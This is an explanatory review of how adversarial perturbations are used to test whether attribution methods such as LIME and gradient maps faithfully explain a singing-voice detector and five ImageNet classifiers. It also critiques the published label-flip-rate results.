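# Perturbation-based tests of explanation quality for image and audio neural networks

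## What an explanation method claims and how changing the input can test it

An explanation method, or explainer, takes one input to a neural network, such as a photograph or a short audio clip, and scores its parts by their importance to the network's prediction. Each score is called an attribution. A positive attribution means the part counted towards the prediction, and a negative one means it counted against it. For images, people usually view attributions as a heatmap over the picture. Engineers use these heatmaps to debug networks, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis.

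A heatmap is a claim about the network, and it can be wrong. Perturbation-based tests check the claim by changing the parts of the input that the explainer marked, running the network again and recording what happens to the output.

### From an input to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers and computes one score for each class it can recognise. Its label is the class with the highest score, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write as

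class(x) = argmax_c S_c(x),

where S_c(x) is the score of class c for the input x. Many networks then apply a softmax, which turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. This adds a small complication, because the probability of "dog" can rise when the score of "cat" falls, even if the score of "dog" has not moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with raw scores for this reason.

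Networks for sound often take a spectrogram as input, which is also a grid. Time runs along one side and frequency along the other, and each cell holds the strength of the sound in one frequency band at one moment. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) examines a singing-voice detector that takes a grid of 80 bands by 115 time frames, about 1.6 seconds of music. The detector outputs one number, and the label is "sing" if that number is above 0.51 and "no sing" if it is below.

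The score changes continuously, but the label changes only when the score crosses a boundary. If the detector's output drops from 0.95 to 0.55, most of the margin is gone but the label is still "sing", whereas a drop from 0.52 to 0.50 changes the label. With many classes, the label changes when the top class's score falls below the runner-up's. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) shows a photograph to which a network gave probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". Taking 0.09 off the first class would change that label even if no other class gained probability. The same loss would not change the label of a photograph with a top probability of 0.98. A test that counts changed labels and a test that tracks scores can therefore give different results for the same explanation.

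### How the explainers work

Some explainers give every pixel its own attribution. Others divide the input into segments, which are groups of pixels or blocks of a spectrogram, and score and change each segment as one unit. For photographs, an algorithm such as SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) groups similar neighbouring pixels into irregular patches. Praher and colleagues cut their spectrograms into a grid of 20 rectangles, each 20 bands high and 23 frames wide.

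LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, and it needs no access to the inside of the network. It hides a random subset of the segments, by graying them out in an image or writing in the mean value of a spectrogram, and records the network's output. After many such trials it fits a linear model to the results:

g(z′) = b + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d,

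where z′ᵢ is 1 if segment i was visible and 0 if it was hidden. The fit gives more weight to trials that hid little, and the coefficient wᵢ becomes the attribution of segment i. Twenty segments allow just over a million patterns of hidden and visible; Praher and colleagues sampled 8,192 of them per explanation. A linear model has no term for a segment that matters only in the company of another, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

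A second family uses gradients, the derivatives of a class score with respect to the input. The plain gradient, from Simonyan and colleagues, measures how much the score changes when one pixel changes slightly. The larger a pixel's gradient, the smaller the change to that pixel needed to move the score by a given amount.

Tiny changes can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, a function f that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit at all, although f would be 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ (for images usually a black picture) and adds up the gradients along the straight line to the real input:

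IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation, which runs backwards through the network's layers. Most of these layers contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also blocked negative gradients at these units during the backward pass. This leaves only signals that raise the activity of later units, and the resulting pictures are very crisp.

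Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled because gradients fluctuate sharply between inputs that a person could not tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their maps. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further improvement beyond 50 copies. VarGrad, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), takes the variance of these maps instead of their average, so it marks the pixels whose gradient varies most across the copies. Both methods can be used with any of the gradient methods above.

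Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each showing where in the picture a learned pattern appears. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map, uses that average as the map's weight, sums the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. On the older networks used in the paper, the result was a 14 by 14 grid stretched over the photograph.

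*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output score among the input pixels. Working back from the output, each neuron passes its share to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Apart from small corrections, the total stays the same from layer to layer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), compares this to the conservation of current in an electrical circuit.

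### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

These methods often produce different maps for the same photograph and network, so a user has to decide which to believe. A user who picks the map that looks right is judging its plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the network does with the input, and a map can have either quality without the other.

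Adebayo and colleagues showed this by replacing the learned weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers. They worked layer by layer from the output down until nothing the network had learned was left, making a new map of the same bird photograph at each stage. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The guided backpropagation map stayed nearly the same, and it looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a network. A map that is the same for a trained and an untrained network carries no information about what the training achieved, even if a crisp outline of a bird seems a plausible explanation for the label "bird".

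Researchers still use this check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a newer type of image network. But the check can only rule methods out, because a map that depends on the weights may still depend on them in the wrong way.

Terminology varies between papers. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, use "plausibility" for roughly what Samek and colleagues call "faithfulness", and Praher and colleagues write of "veridical" explanations.

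Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no list of correct explanations to compare with. People can label photographs to check a classifier, but to write down the correct explanation, an expert would already have to understand how the network reaches its decision, which is what the explanation was meant to show. Human-drawn boxes around the object are a poor substitute. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. An explanation that marks the snow is correct for this classifier, but it would fail any comparison with a box around the animal.

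Even complete knowledge of a network would not always determine which explanation is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, measured against a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, the smaller value. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the two variables could change from their baseline to their actual values, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), argues more generally that every attribution method rests on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the input with, so asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed.

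That is a serious objection to any test meant to find the single correct heatmap. It is less serious if a researcher only wants to know whether the label changes when they alter the parts of an input that the explainer marked as important. That question has a definite answer for every input, provided the researcher states how they altered those parts.

### Adversarial examples

One way to change the input comes from research on adversarial attacks. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network predict a different class. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, add that a person would still give the altered input its original label. The adversarial perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the clean one.

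Making one resembles training in reverse. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. The attacker picks a target label t and a loss L that measures how far the network's output is from t. Starting from no perturbation at all (δ = 0), the attacker repeats the step

δ ← clip_ε(δ − η · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), t))),

which nudges every pixel or spectrogram cell by a small amount η in the direction that lowers the loss. The clipping keeps each total change within ±ε.

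Very small changes to individual pixels are enough to move the score because their effects add up over many pixels. A common input size for image networks is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, shifting each one by ε in the direction that raises the score would raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels. Real networks are not linear, but Samek and colleagues list this accumulation as one cause of the problem, along with noisy gradients.

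A perturbation that changes the label is useful for testing explanation methods because it is the only difference between the clean and altered inputs, so it must have caused the change. However, it usually covers the whole input, which makes it hard to know which part of it changed the label. Praher and colleagues caution that the parts where the perturbation is largest are not necessarily the ones that matter most.

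### Taking away and adding

A researcher can run the test in two directions. The older one removes what the explanation marks as important. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a picture and watched the classifier's output to find which parts were important. A removal test uses the same operation to evaluate an explainer. Samek and colleagues do this with a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog that the network VGG-16 labels correctly. The explainer ranks the pixels, and the tester removes them in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the score for the dog's class. If the ranking is faithful, the score should drop fast, and the network will eventually stop giving the correct label.

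The values that replace removed pixels are called the fill. Samek and colleagues used inpainting, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings. Any fill produces an artificial image, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop simply because the image is unlike anything in the training data. The dog example shows a related problem. Removing a tenth of the pixels, chosen using integrated gradients, eliminated most of the score even though the dog still looked almost intact, so the removal had in effect produced an adversarial example.

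A tester can also add content to the input instead of removing it. For example, an adversarial perturbation might change a singing detector's label for a clip of music without singing from "no sing" to "sing". The tester uses LIME to explain the wrong label and gets, say, the three most important of the 20 segments. The tester then adds the perturbation to the clean spectrogram in those three segments only. If LIME identified the segments responsible, the label should change to "sing" again. The label flip rate is the share of inputs for which this happens. This test needs no fill values because every cell holds either its clean value or its perturbed one.

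Removing the marked parts tests whether they were needed for the old label, while adding them tests whether they are enough to produce the new one. Suppose a perturbation has two strong segments, and either alone would lift the detector's output above the 0.51 threshold. An explainer that marks only one of them passes when the tester adds that segment to the clean clip. It fails when the tester removes the segment from the attacked clip, because the other segment keeps the label at "sing". If the output crosses the threshold only when both segments are present, the same explainer fails the addition test and passes the removal test.

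## Adding adversarial changes where the explanation points: a singing voice detector

Praher and colleagues tested LIME on singing voice detection partly because these networks have a documented weakness. *Fooling Singing Voice Detection CNNs with Hand-Drawn Examples*, a web demo by the developer f0k, lets people draw lines on the spectrogram of a piano recording and plots the output of a leading 2016 detector, a convolutional neural network (CNN). The demo suggests that the detector relied only on sloped or wiggly lines. A piano note leaves a straight horizontal line, whereas a voice slides between notes and wavers on them, so wiggly lines usually do indicate singing, but the network responds to hand-drawn ones as if they were singing too.

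Praher and colleagues started with drawings of this kind. They picked one random excerpt from each of 16 songs that their detector labelled "no sing", drew on its spectrogram, and adjusted the drawing until the label changed to "sing". Then they used LIME to explain the new label. In the three examples they print, LIME's three highest-weighted segments fall on the drawing, and its linear model fits the network's outputs fairly well. They do not give a success rate over all 16 songs.

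Praher and colleagues remark that results like these might persuade people to trust LIME, but a drawing is an easy case. It is a large change in a few segments, and LIME erases it whenever it replaces those segments with a mean value. For a harder test, they needed a cause of the prediction that nobody would notice by looking or listening, so they used adversarial perturbations.

### The detector and the attacks

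Praher and colleagues used Jamendo, a public dataset of 93 songs, about six hours in all, with annotations of where singing starts and stops. They trained the network on 61 songs, tuned their settings on 16 and kept 16 for testing. The network used an existing design by Schlüter and Lehner. It takes an 80 by 115 spectrogram as input and predicts whether someone is singing in the middle frame.

This version of the detector was wrong on 11.5% of the test data, averaged over five training runs. Schlüter and Lehner reported 5.5%, but they also trained on a larger private collection. The experiment therefore uses explanations of a decent detector, though not the best one available.

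The attack adapts one that Carlini and Wagner devised for speech recognition. It resembles the loop in the previous section, with one addition, a penalty on the size of the perturbation:

L_total = ‖δ‖² + α · L(f(x + δ), t).

Here δ, t and L mean the same as before, and ‖δ‖² is the sum of the perturbation's squared values. The weight α sets how much changing the label matters relative to keeping the perturbation small. Praher and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps per attack and chose the settings that changed the most labels on the tuning songs.

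They ran two versions. One altered the spectrogram directly. The other altered the audio waveform, and δ was the spectrogram of the altered sound minus the original spectrogram. They included both because a change to the waveform may obey constraints that LIME, which only works on the spectrogram, has trouble detecting.

The spectrogram attack changed the label of 28.4% of excerpts and the waveform attack 60.5%. In the notes to their code, Praher and colleagues suggest that these figures are low because they perturbed whole songs, while each excerpt had its own target label. Excerpts overlap heavily, so a change that pushes one towards "sing" also alters its neighbours, some of which may need to move towards "no sing".

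### From a changed label to a rate

For each excerpt with a successful attack, the test has five steps:

1. Take the clean spectrogram x, the attacked spectrogram x + δ, and the new label.
2. Use LIME to explain the new label on the attacked spectrogram, which gives a ranking of the 20 segments.
3. Cut δ into 20 pieces along the borders of the same segments.
4. Add to the clean spectrogram only the pieces of δ that lie in LIME's top k segments.
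5. Run the network on the result and check whether the label differs from that of the clean spectrogram.

Written as a formula, the partly attacked spectrogram is

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = x + Σ_{j ∈ T_k} m_j ⊙ δ,

where T_k is the set of the k top-ranked segments, m_j is a grid with ones inside segment j and zeros everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies two grids cell by cell. Inside the chosen segments x⁽ᵏ⁾ therefore has the attacked values, and outside them it has the clean ones. Over N excerpts, the label flip rate is

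LFR(k) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[class(xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≠ class(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Praher and colleagues introduced this procedure and called each changed label a label flip. Hoedt and colleagues, who include all four members of the original team, gave the rate its name a year later.

Suppose the detector's output is 0.30 for a clean excerpt and 0.70 after the attack. Adding LIME's top three pieces of δ to the clean excerpt raises the output to 0.48, just below the 0.51 threshold, so the excerpt counts as a failure at k = 3, as it would if the output had not changed. If a fourth piece raises the output to 0.56, the excerpt counts as a success at k = 4.

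The curve's two endpoints are the same for every explainer. At k = 0 nothing has changed, so the rate is 0%. At k = 20 the whole perturbation is back in place, and the sample contains only successful attacks, so the rate is 100%. Explainers can differ only in how quickly the rate rises in between. The rate does not have to rise at every step, because the attack tuned all the pieces together and one piece may lower the output when some of the others are missing.

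### What three segments could do

For each attack, Praher and colleagues randomly selected 10 attacked excerpts per test song whose prediction had changed from "sing" to "no sing", and 10 whose prediction had changed the other way. That gives at most 160 excerpts for each combination of attack and direction. They first tested k = 3, which they considered a reasonable number of segments to show a user.

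Adversarial perturbations in LIME's top three segments changed the label of 21% to 53% of excerpts. Three segments are 15% of the spectrogram, so it would be unfair to expect 100%. To judge these rates, we need to know how often perturbing a different choice of segments would have changed the label.

Praher and colleagues used a magnitude baseline to show what a well-chosen set of k segments can do. It doesn't use LIME. Instead, it picks the segments where the perturbation δ is largest, measured by the sum of its squared values in each segment. The baseline can't be used to explain an ordinary prediction because it requires the perturbation, which only the attacker knows.

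The baseline flipped more labels than LIME at almost every k, for both attacks and in both directions. LIME needed nearly all 20 segments to get close to 100%. For the spectrogram attack, Hoedt and colleagues report that the baseline needed only a fraction of the segments.

At k = 3 the gap is harder to determine, because both papers show the baseline's rates only as a curve. In setting up another experiment, Hoedt and colleagues mention that the largest piece of the perturbation was enough to flip the prediction for 52 excerpts under the spectrogram attack, the three largest for 146, and the five largest for 215. If they used the same sample as the 2021 paper, which their identical LIME results suggest, there were at most 320 excerpts, and the baseline's rate at k = 3 was at least 46%, compared with 41% and 32% for LIME in the two directions. The baseline was better, but it may also have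 failed on about half of the excerpts, so a good part of LIME's apparent failure at k = 3 could be because three segments are often too few.

Running the network on every set of three segments would show whether any set flips an excerpt's label. Twenty segments allow 1,140 such sets, and LIME already runs the network 8,192 times for each explanation, about seven times as many. If no set flips the label, then failing to find one is not a flaw in LIME. Praher and colleagues do not report such a search, so the magnitude baseline is only a lower limit on what was possible.

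The paper cautions that the largest changes are not necessarily the most influential, yet the baseline does very well. The size penalty in the attack is a likely reason. It pulls every cell of δ towards zero, so a cell can only keep a large change if that change helps enough to produce the target label. If the attack ran until these two effects balanced, the change in each cell would be proportional to the cell's effect on the loss, unless it hit the clipping limit. Real attacks only approximate this balance, but the size of a change still carries information about its influence here. An attack without the penalty might produce a much weaker baseline.

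### Every segment with a positive weight

Three may have been the wrong number of segments, so Praher and colleagues also tried adding all the segments that LIME weighted positively. For each excerpt, they used the same number of segments for the magnitude baseline.

| Attack and change of label | LIME, top 3 | LIME, all positive | Largest changes, same number as "all positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
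| Waveform, "no sing" to "sing" | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| Waveform, "sing" to "no sing" | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Spectrogram, "no sing" to "sing" | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Spectrogram, "sing" to "no sing" | 32% | 44% | 55% |

This comparison is better evidence against LIME than the one at k = 3, because the baseline's results show that this number of segments is usually enough to create a "sing" label, and LIME still missed some of those cases. The gap is largest for the waveform attack from "sing" to "no sing", where LIME's selection flipped 49% of labels and the baseline's flipped 74%.

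With only 160 excerpts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because up to 10 of the excerpts come from the same song. The difference between 86% and 91% is therefore weak evidence. The gaps between LIME and the baseline are more reliable than the standard error suggests, because both methods used the same excerpts and the baseline came out ahead in all four rows.

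The direction of the change matters at least as much as the choice of method. Turning "no sing" into "sing" was easier in every column. Even the baseline, which used knowledge of the perturbation, reached only 55% and 74% in the other direction. The drawings suggest that a few voice-like lines anywhere in the excerpt may be enough for "sing". If so, an attacker who wants that label could succeed with changes in one place, whereas an attacker who wants "no sing" would have to suppress the evidence of singing wherever it occurs. Adding a few pieces of the perturbation would then leave much of the voice untouched. Praher and colleagues did not test this, and the number of positive segments may also differ between the two directions. But the 21% is not a pure measure of how badly LIME did.

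### How much depends on LIME's settings

LIME picks its trials at random, so two runs on the same excerpt can give different top threes with too few trials. Praher and colleagues checked this on some of their explanations and judged 8,192 trials sufficient.

Earlier work on a closely related detector gives some reason for doubt. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) studied SoundLIME, a version of LIME for audio. They divided each of 400 Jamendo excerpts into ten time slices, explained each excerpt five times, and counted how many different slices ranked in the top three across the five runs. A perfectly stable method would give a count of three. They judged the explanations stable only with 50,000 or more perturbed samples, where the median count was four. A previous experiment with 80 excerpts had suggested that 5,000 samples were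 enough.

The two setups differ in their segments and exact network, so the 50,000 figure does not transfer directly. But if LIME was also unstable in the flip experiments, some of its failures came from using too few samples, and using more might have improved its results.

LIME's explanations may also depend on the values it uses to fill hidden segments. Mishra and colleagues compared five options: zeros, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's mean, and random noise. On eight excerpts, different fills produced top-three segments that overlapped little. Praher and colleagues tried zeros, the minimum and the mean, found similar-looking results, and reported only those for the mean. These findings are compatible because a flip rate is an average over many excerpts, and it can stay about the same while the explanation of each excerpt changes.

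### The missing random choice

The magnitude baseline compares LIME with a good choice of segments. Praher and colleagues report no comparison with a random choice, so we can't tell how much of the 21 to 53% is due to LIME. If three random segments flipped 35% of the "no sing" excerpts under the spectrogram attack, LIME's explanations, at 41%, would be close to useless, but if they flipped only 5%, LIME would have found much of what matters to the detector, even though the magnitude baseline did better.

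*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) includes such a check in a later test. It combines clean and attacked values with the same formula, but explains the original input instead of the attacked one. The test first replaces the features that the explainer ranked highest, in steps up to half of the input, and then does the same starting with the lowest-ranked. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall faster when the highest-ranked features are replaced first. With a random ranking, the two accuracy curves should coincide on average, and any lasting gap points to a flaw in the test.

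On image, audio and brain-signal (EEG) tasks, Hsieh and colleagues found that this gap was generally closer to zero with adversarial values than with zeros or interpolated values. This gives some support to copying attacked values into a clean input, but it does not establish how far LIME was above chance on the singing detector. Their audio tasks were spoken digits, environmental sounds and acoustic scenes, and they tested only gradient-based explainers on audio.

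### What Praher and colleagues concluded

Praher and colleagues conclude that explainers like LIME, which do not use the network's internals, often miss the most important parts of the input, except where the cause is easy to see. They also conclude that people who judge explanations by whether they look reasonable accept some that do not reveal the real cause. Their further experiments, on perturbations confined to known segments and on LIME's own fidelity score, supported these conclusions.

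The second conclusion is well supported. LIME did well on the drawings, where anyone could see the answer, but much less well on perturbations that nobody could see, so someone who judged it by the drawings alone would have overrated it.

The first claim is broader than the evidence, which covers one explainer and one detector. Hoedt and colleagues more carefully call their results counterexamples to the claim that LIME can faithfully explain any classifier. Because that claim is universal, one detector could be enough to refute it. The refutation still assumes that an explanation is wrong whenever its segments fail to flip the label. This assumption is open to dispute because LIME compares each attacked segment with a mean value, while the flip test compares it with the clean segment.

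The selection of excerpts also limits the results. The test excludes excerpts whose attack failed, because they have no new label to explain. This removed about 72% of excerpts for the spectrogram attack and 40% for the waveform attack. The detector was probably less certain about the remaining excerpts to begin with, since a small change can move an output across the threshold if it starts nearby. Flipping their labels would then also take fewer segments, so the flip rates may be higher than they would be for a typical excerpt under a stronger attack.

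It also means that the two attacks were tested on different selections of music, so the difference between 53% for the waveform and 41% for the spectrogram could come from the attacks themselves or from which excerpts each attack managed to change. Every explanation in the flip test was for a label that an attack had forced on the network, so these experiments did not measure how well LIME explains the detector's ordinary decisions on unaltered songs.

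## The same test on five image classifiers

Hoedt and colleagues repeated the flip test on photographs, with more networks, more explainers and far more data than in the singing experiments. They used five pretrained classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and Inception v3) that sort pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All five are now old. AlexNet, the oldest and simplest, dates from 2012 and correctly labels 57% of ImageNet's validation images, which developers keep out of training. VGG16 reaches 72%, and the other three reach 76 or 77%.

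The test covered 13 explainers. Four were LIME, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. The other nine combined each of the three gradient methods with each of three kinds of smoothing: SmoothGrad, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging. Each smoothed map used 25 noisy copies of the image. To save time, LIME used 512 trials per explanation instead of the 8,192 used for audio.

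The team attacked each network with the sign-step loop described earlier, using a random wrong class as the target and at most 100 steps. The attack changed the label of at least 99.7% of the 50,000 validation images on every network, so these results largely avoid the selection problem of the audio test, where most of the spectrogram attacks failed. Explanations take a lot of computation, so the flip rates come from a tenth of the images, about 5,000. A flip rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the singing detector.

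With a thousand classes, "flip" also has a looser meaning, because the test counts any change from the clean label. A partly attacked picture can therefore pass without reaching the attacker's target class.

### From pixel scores to segment scores

LIME scores segments and the gradient methods score pixels, so a comparison needs a common unit. Göpfert and colleagues had used pixels, giving every pixel the LIME weight of its segment and keeping the same number of top pixels from each explainer. Hoedt and colleagues thought this might be unfair to gradient methods, whose scores are often scattered over the whole picture even when they are densest around the right region. They also point out that papers usually present these methods as ways to highlight regions. So they tried three ways of converting pixel scores into segment scores: averaging the raw scores in a segment, their absolute values,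 or only the positive scores.

The choice matters because gradients often change sign from one pixel to the next. If half the pixels in a segment score +4 and the other half −4, the raw average is 0 and the absolute average is 4. In preliminary experiments the absolute average gave the highest flip rates, so the published results all use

A_j = (1/|S_j|) · Σ_{p ∈ S_j} |a_p|,

where S_j is the set of pixels in segment j, |S_j| is their number and a_p is the attribution of pixel p.

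The paper doesn't explain why absolute values did best, but the arithmetic of the attack suggests a reason. For small changes, adding segment j of the perturbation changes the attacker's objective by about Σ δ_p·g_p, summed over the segment's pixels, where δ_p is the change to pixel p and g_p is the gradient there. A sign-step attack changes each pixel by roughly the same amount ε, in whichever direction helps the attacker, so every term is about ε·|g_p| and none of them cancel. Absolute gradients measure this effect fairly directly, while in a raw average the positive and negative gradients mostly cancel.

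Choosing the conversion with the best flip rate out of three gave the gradient methods an advantage, because the test also measured flip rate. The chosen conversion also discarded the sign of the attributions, so a segment that counted strongly against the new label can rank as high as one that counted for it.

### What three segments could do

The team divided each picture into either a 4 by 4 grid of squares or irregular SLIC segments, then added the perturbation to each explainer's top three segments. Each table cell gives the label flip rate in percent, with the result for SLIC segments before the slash and the result for squares after it.

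| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 / 41.1 | 52.2 / 38.9 | 57.8 / 41.5 | 60.2 / 43.8 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 / 28.1 | 40.9 / 27.7 | 40.6 / 27.7 | 49.4 / 31.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7 / 17.5 | 27.2 / 15.6 | 27.1 / 15.4 | 36.2 / 17.6 |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8 / 13.9 | 22.4 / 13.0 | 22.8 / 12.3 | 19.4 / 9.3 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 / 15.1 | 28.1 / 15.0 | 26.5 / 14.5 | 27.9 / 13.0 |

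With SLIC segments, LIME beat all 12 other explainers on every network, leading the next best by 4 to 9 percentage points. It lost this lead with squares, and when the smoothed methods were included, it came first on none of the five networks, although some of the gaps were too small to be meaningful.

Guided backpropagation did surprisingly well on AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, given that its maps barely change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Perturbing segments full of edges may affect these networks strongly, so that even a method close to an edge detector picks out segments that matter. Running a real edge detector through the same test would have been an easy way to check this.

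With SLIC segments, every kind of smoothing raised the rates of the plain gradient and integrated gradients on ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and Inception v3. For example, SmoothGrad raised the plain gradient's rate on Inception v3 from 26.5% to 35.4%. The paper says that smoothing helped all the smoothed methods on these three networks, but its tables show that guided backpropagation got worse with every kind of smoothing on all five networks. On AlexNet, smoothing lowered the rate of every method it was applied to.

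Hoedt and colleagues also conclude that the standard gradient methods usually outperform their smoothed versions, but at three SLIC segments the smoothed version did worse in only 23 of 45 comparisons. A better summary would be that smoothing helps the plain gradient and integrated gradients on the three more accurate networks and hurts guided backpropagation almost everywhere.

### Eleven segments instead of sixteen

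SLIC's wide apparent lead over squares comes from a comparison of unequal shares of the picture. The paper says that explanations "appear more meaningful" with SLIC segments, but three of those segments cover more area on average than three squares. The team requested 16 segments, and a footnote says SLIC produced approximately that many, but a table in the appendix puts the average at about 11. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, three of 16 squares hold 9,408 pixels (19%), whereas three average-sized segments out of 11 hold about 13,700 (27%). Even an explainer with no skill should do better with the larger share.

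Researchers who compare segmentation algorithms know this problem well. Walther, Giraud and Clément (2026), in *SUPERVISE*, show two algorithms that produced 356 and 427 segments when 350 were requested. Plotting scores against the requested number favours the second algorithm simply because its segments are finer, so *SUPERVISE* plots them against the actual number.

Hoedt and colleagues made a similar correction in a further experiment by adding the same percentage of segments for both shapes. LIME still did better with SLIC. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient did better with squares on all five networks, the opposite of what the table suggests. So the claim that SLIC gives more meaningful explanations holds for LIME but not for these two gradient methods.

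Even the corrected curves match only the number of segments, and SLIC segments vary in size. *MOXIE* (2026), a study of biomedical image classifiers, notes that unequal segments change both what an explanation can show and how its size is counted. Three large patches of sky might cover half of a photograph, while three small patches on a bird cover a twentieth of it. A fair comparison would fix the share of pixels, but the paper has no curve that does this.

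### Why LIME leads only when segments differ in size

Unequal segment sizes might also explain LIME's lead. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) derives the values that LIME's weights approach as the number of trials grows. For a linear model with a black fill, a segment's weight approaches the sum, over its pixels, of the model's coefficient times the pixel's value. In the paper's experiments on networks whose output varies smoothly, LIME's weights were close to the sum of integrated gradients over each segment. For gradient methods, the flip test instead ranked segments by their average score per pixel.

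Suppose one segment has 8,000 pixels with an average score of 2, and another has 2,000 pixels with an average score of 5. Ranking by average puts the small segment first, while ranking by sum puts the large one first, with 16,000 against 10,000. The large segment also adds four times as many altered pixels to the clean picture, and by the first-order estimate above, a segment's effect on the output depends on the sum of its scores. Averaging may therefore have put every gradient method at a disadvantage whenever segments differed in size.

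Squares are all the same size, so sums and averages rank them identically, and LIME no longer leads when they are used. Ranking by averages would also explain why the plain gradient and integrated gradients did relatively worse with SLIC once the percentages matched, because it favors small segments, so a given percentage of segments covers fewer pixels. This is an inference from the published numbers, and nobody appears to have tested it on this data. Repeating the flip test with the gradient methods ranked by sums would show whether it is correct.

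A competing explanation is that SLIC makes LIME itself better. Hiding a whole dog's head may give LIME a cleaner signal than hiding a square that contains half the head and some grass. If so, the effect should depend on the kind of picture, and some evidence suggests that it does. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME on a ResNet-50 that classifies scanned invoices, budgets and forms. With a 4 by 4 grid, LIME ranked the segments almost identically across repeated runs (a rank correlation of 0.98, against 0.79 with SLIC), and its linear model explained 51% of the variation in the network's output, against 22% with SLIC. Text blocks and table columns do not follow patches of similar colour, so SLIC's segments match them poorly.

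The number of segments matters there too. When Telnoff and colleagues combined detected text boxes with finer grids, agreement between runs fell from 0.84 with a 4 by 4 grid to 0.62 with a 30 by 10 grid. They conclude that segmentation is part of the explanation method, not neutral preprocessing. For the ImageNet results, "LIME" in the table therefore covers two explainers, LIME with SLIC and LIME with squares, and only the first can plausibly be called the best.

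Dividing an image into 11 or 16 parts is also very coarse for gradient maps. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) grouped the gradients of ImageNet pictures into segments and chose 1,000 to 2,000 segments per picture, roughly a hundred times as many, as a good compromise between stable and faithful maps. The flip test averages a gradient map over a sixteenth of the image, which removes any fine detail the map gets right.

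### Is AlexNet easier to explain?

Each of the 13 explainers had its highest flip rate on AlexNet and its second highest on VGG16, with both kinds of segment. Hoedt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that explainers work somewhat better on simpler networks.

However, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.10 on AlexNet but only 0.05 on the other networks, because the team chose settings for each network that changed the most labels with the least visible difference. A higher limit allows a larger change in each segment, which should make any three segments more effective.

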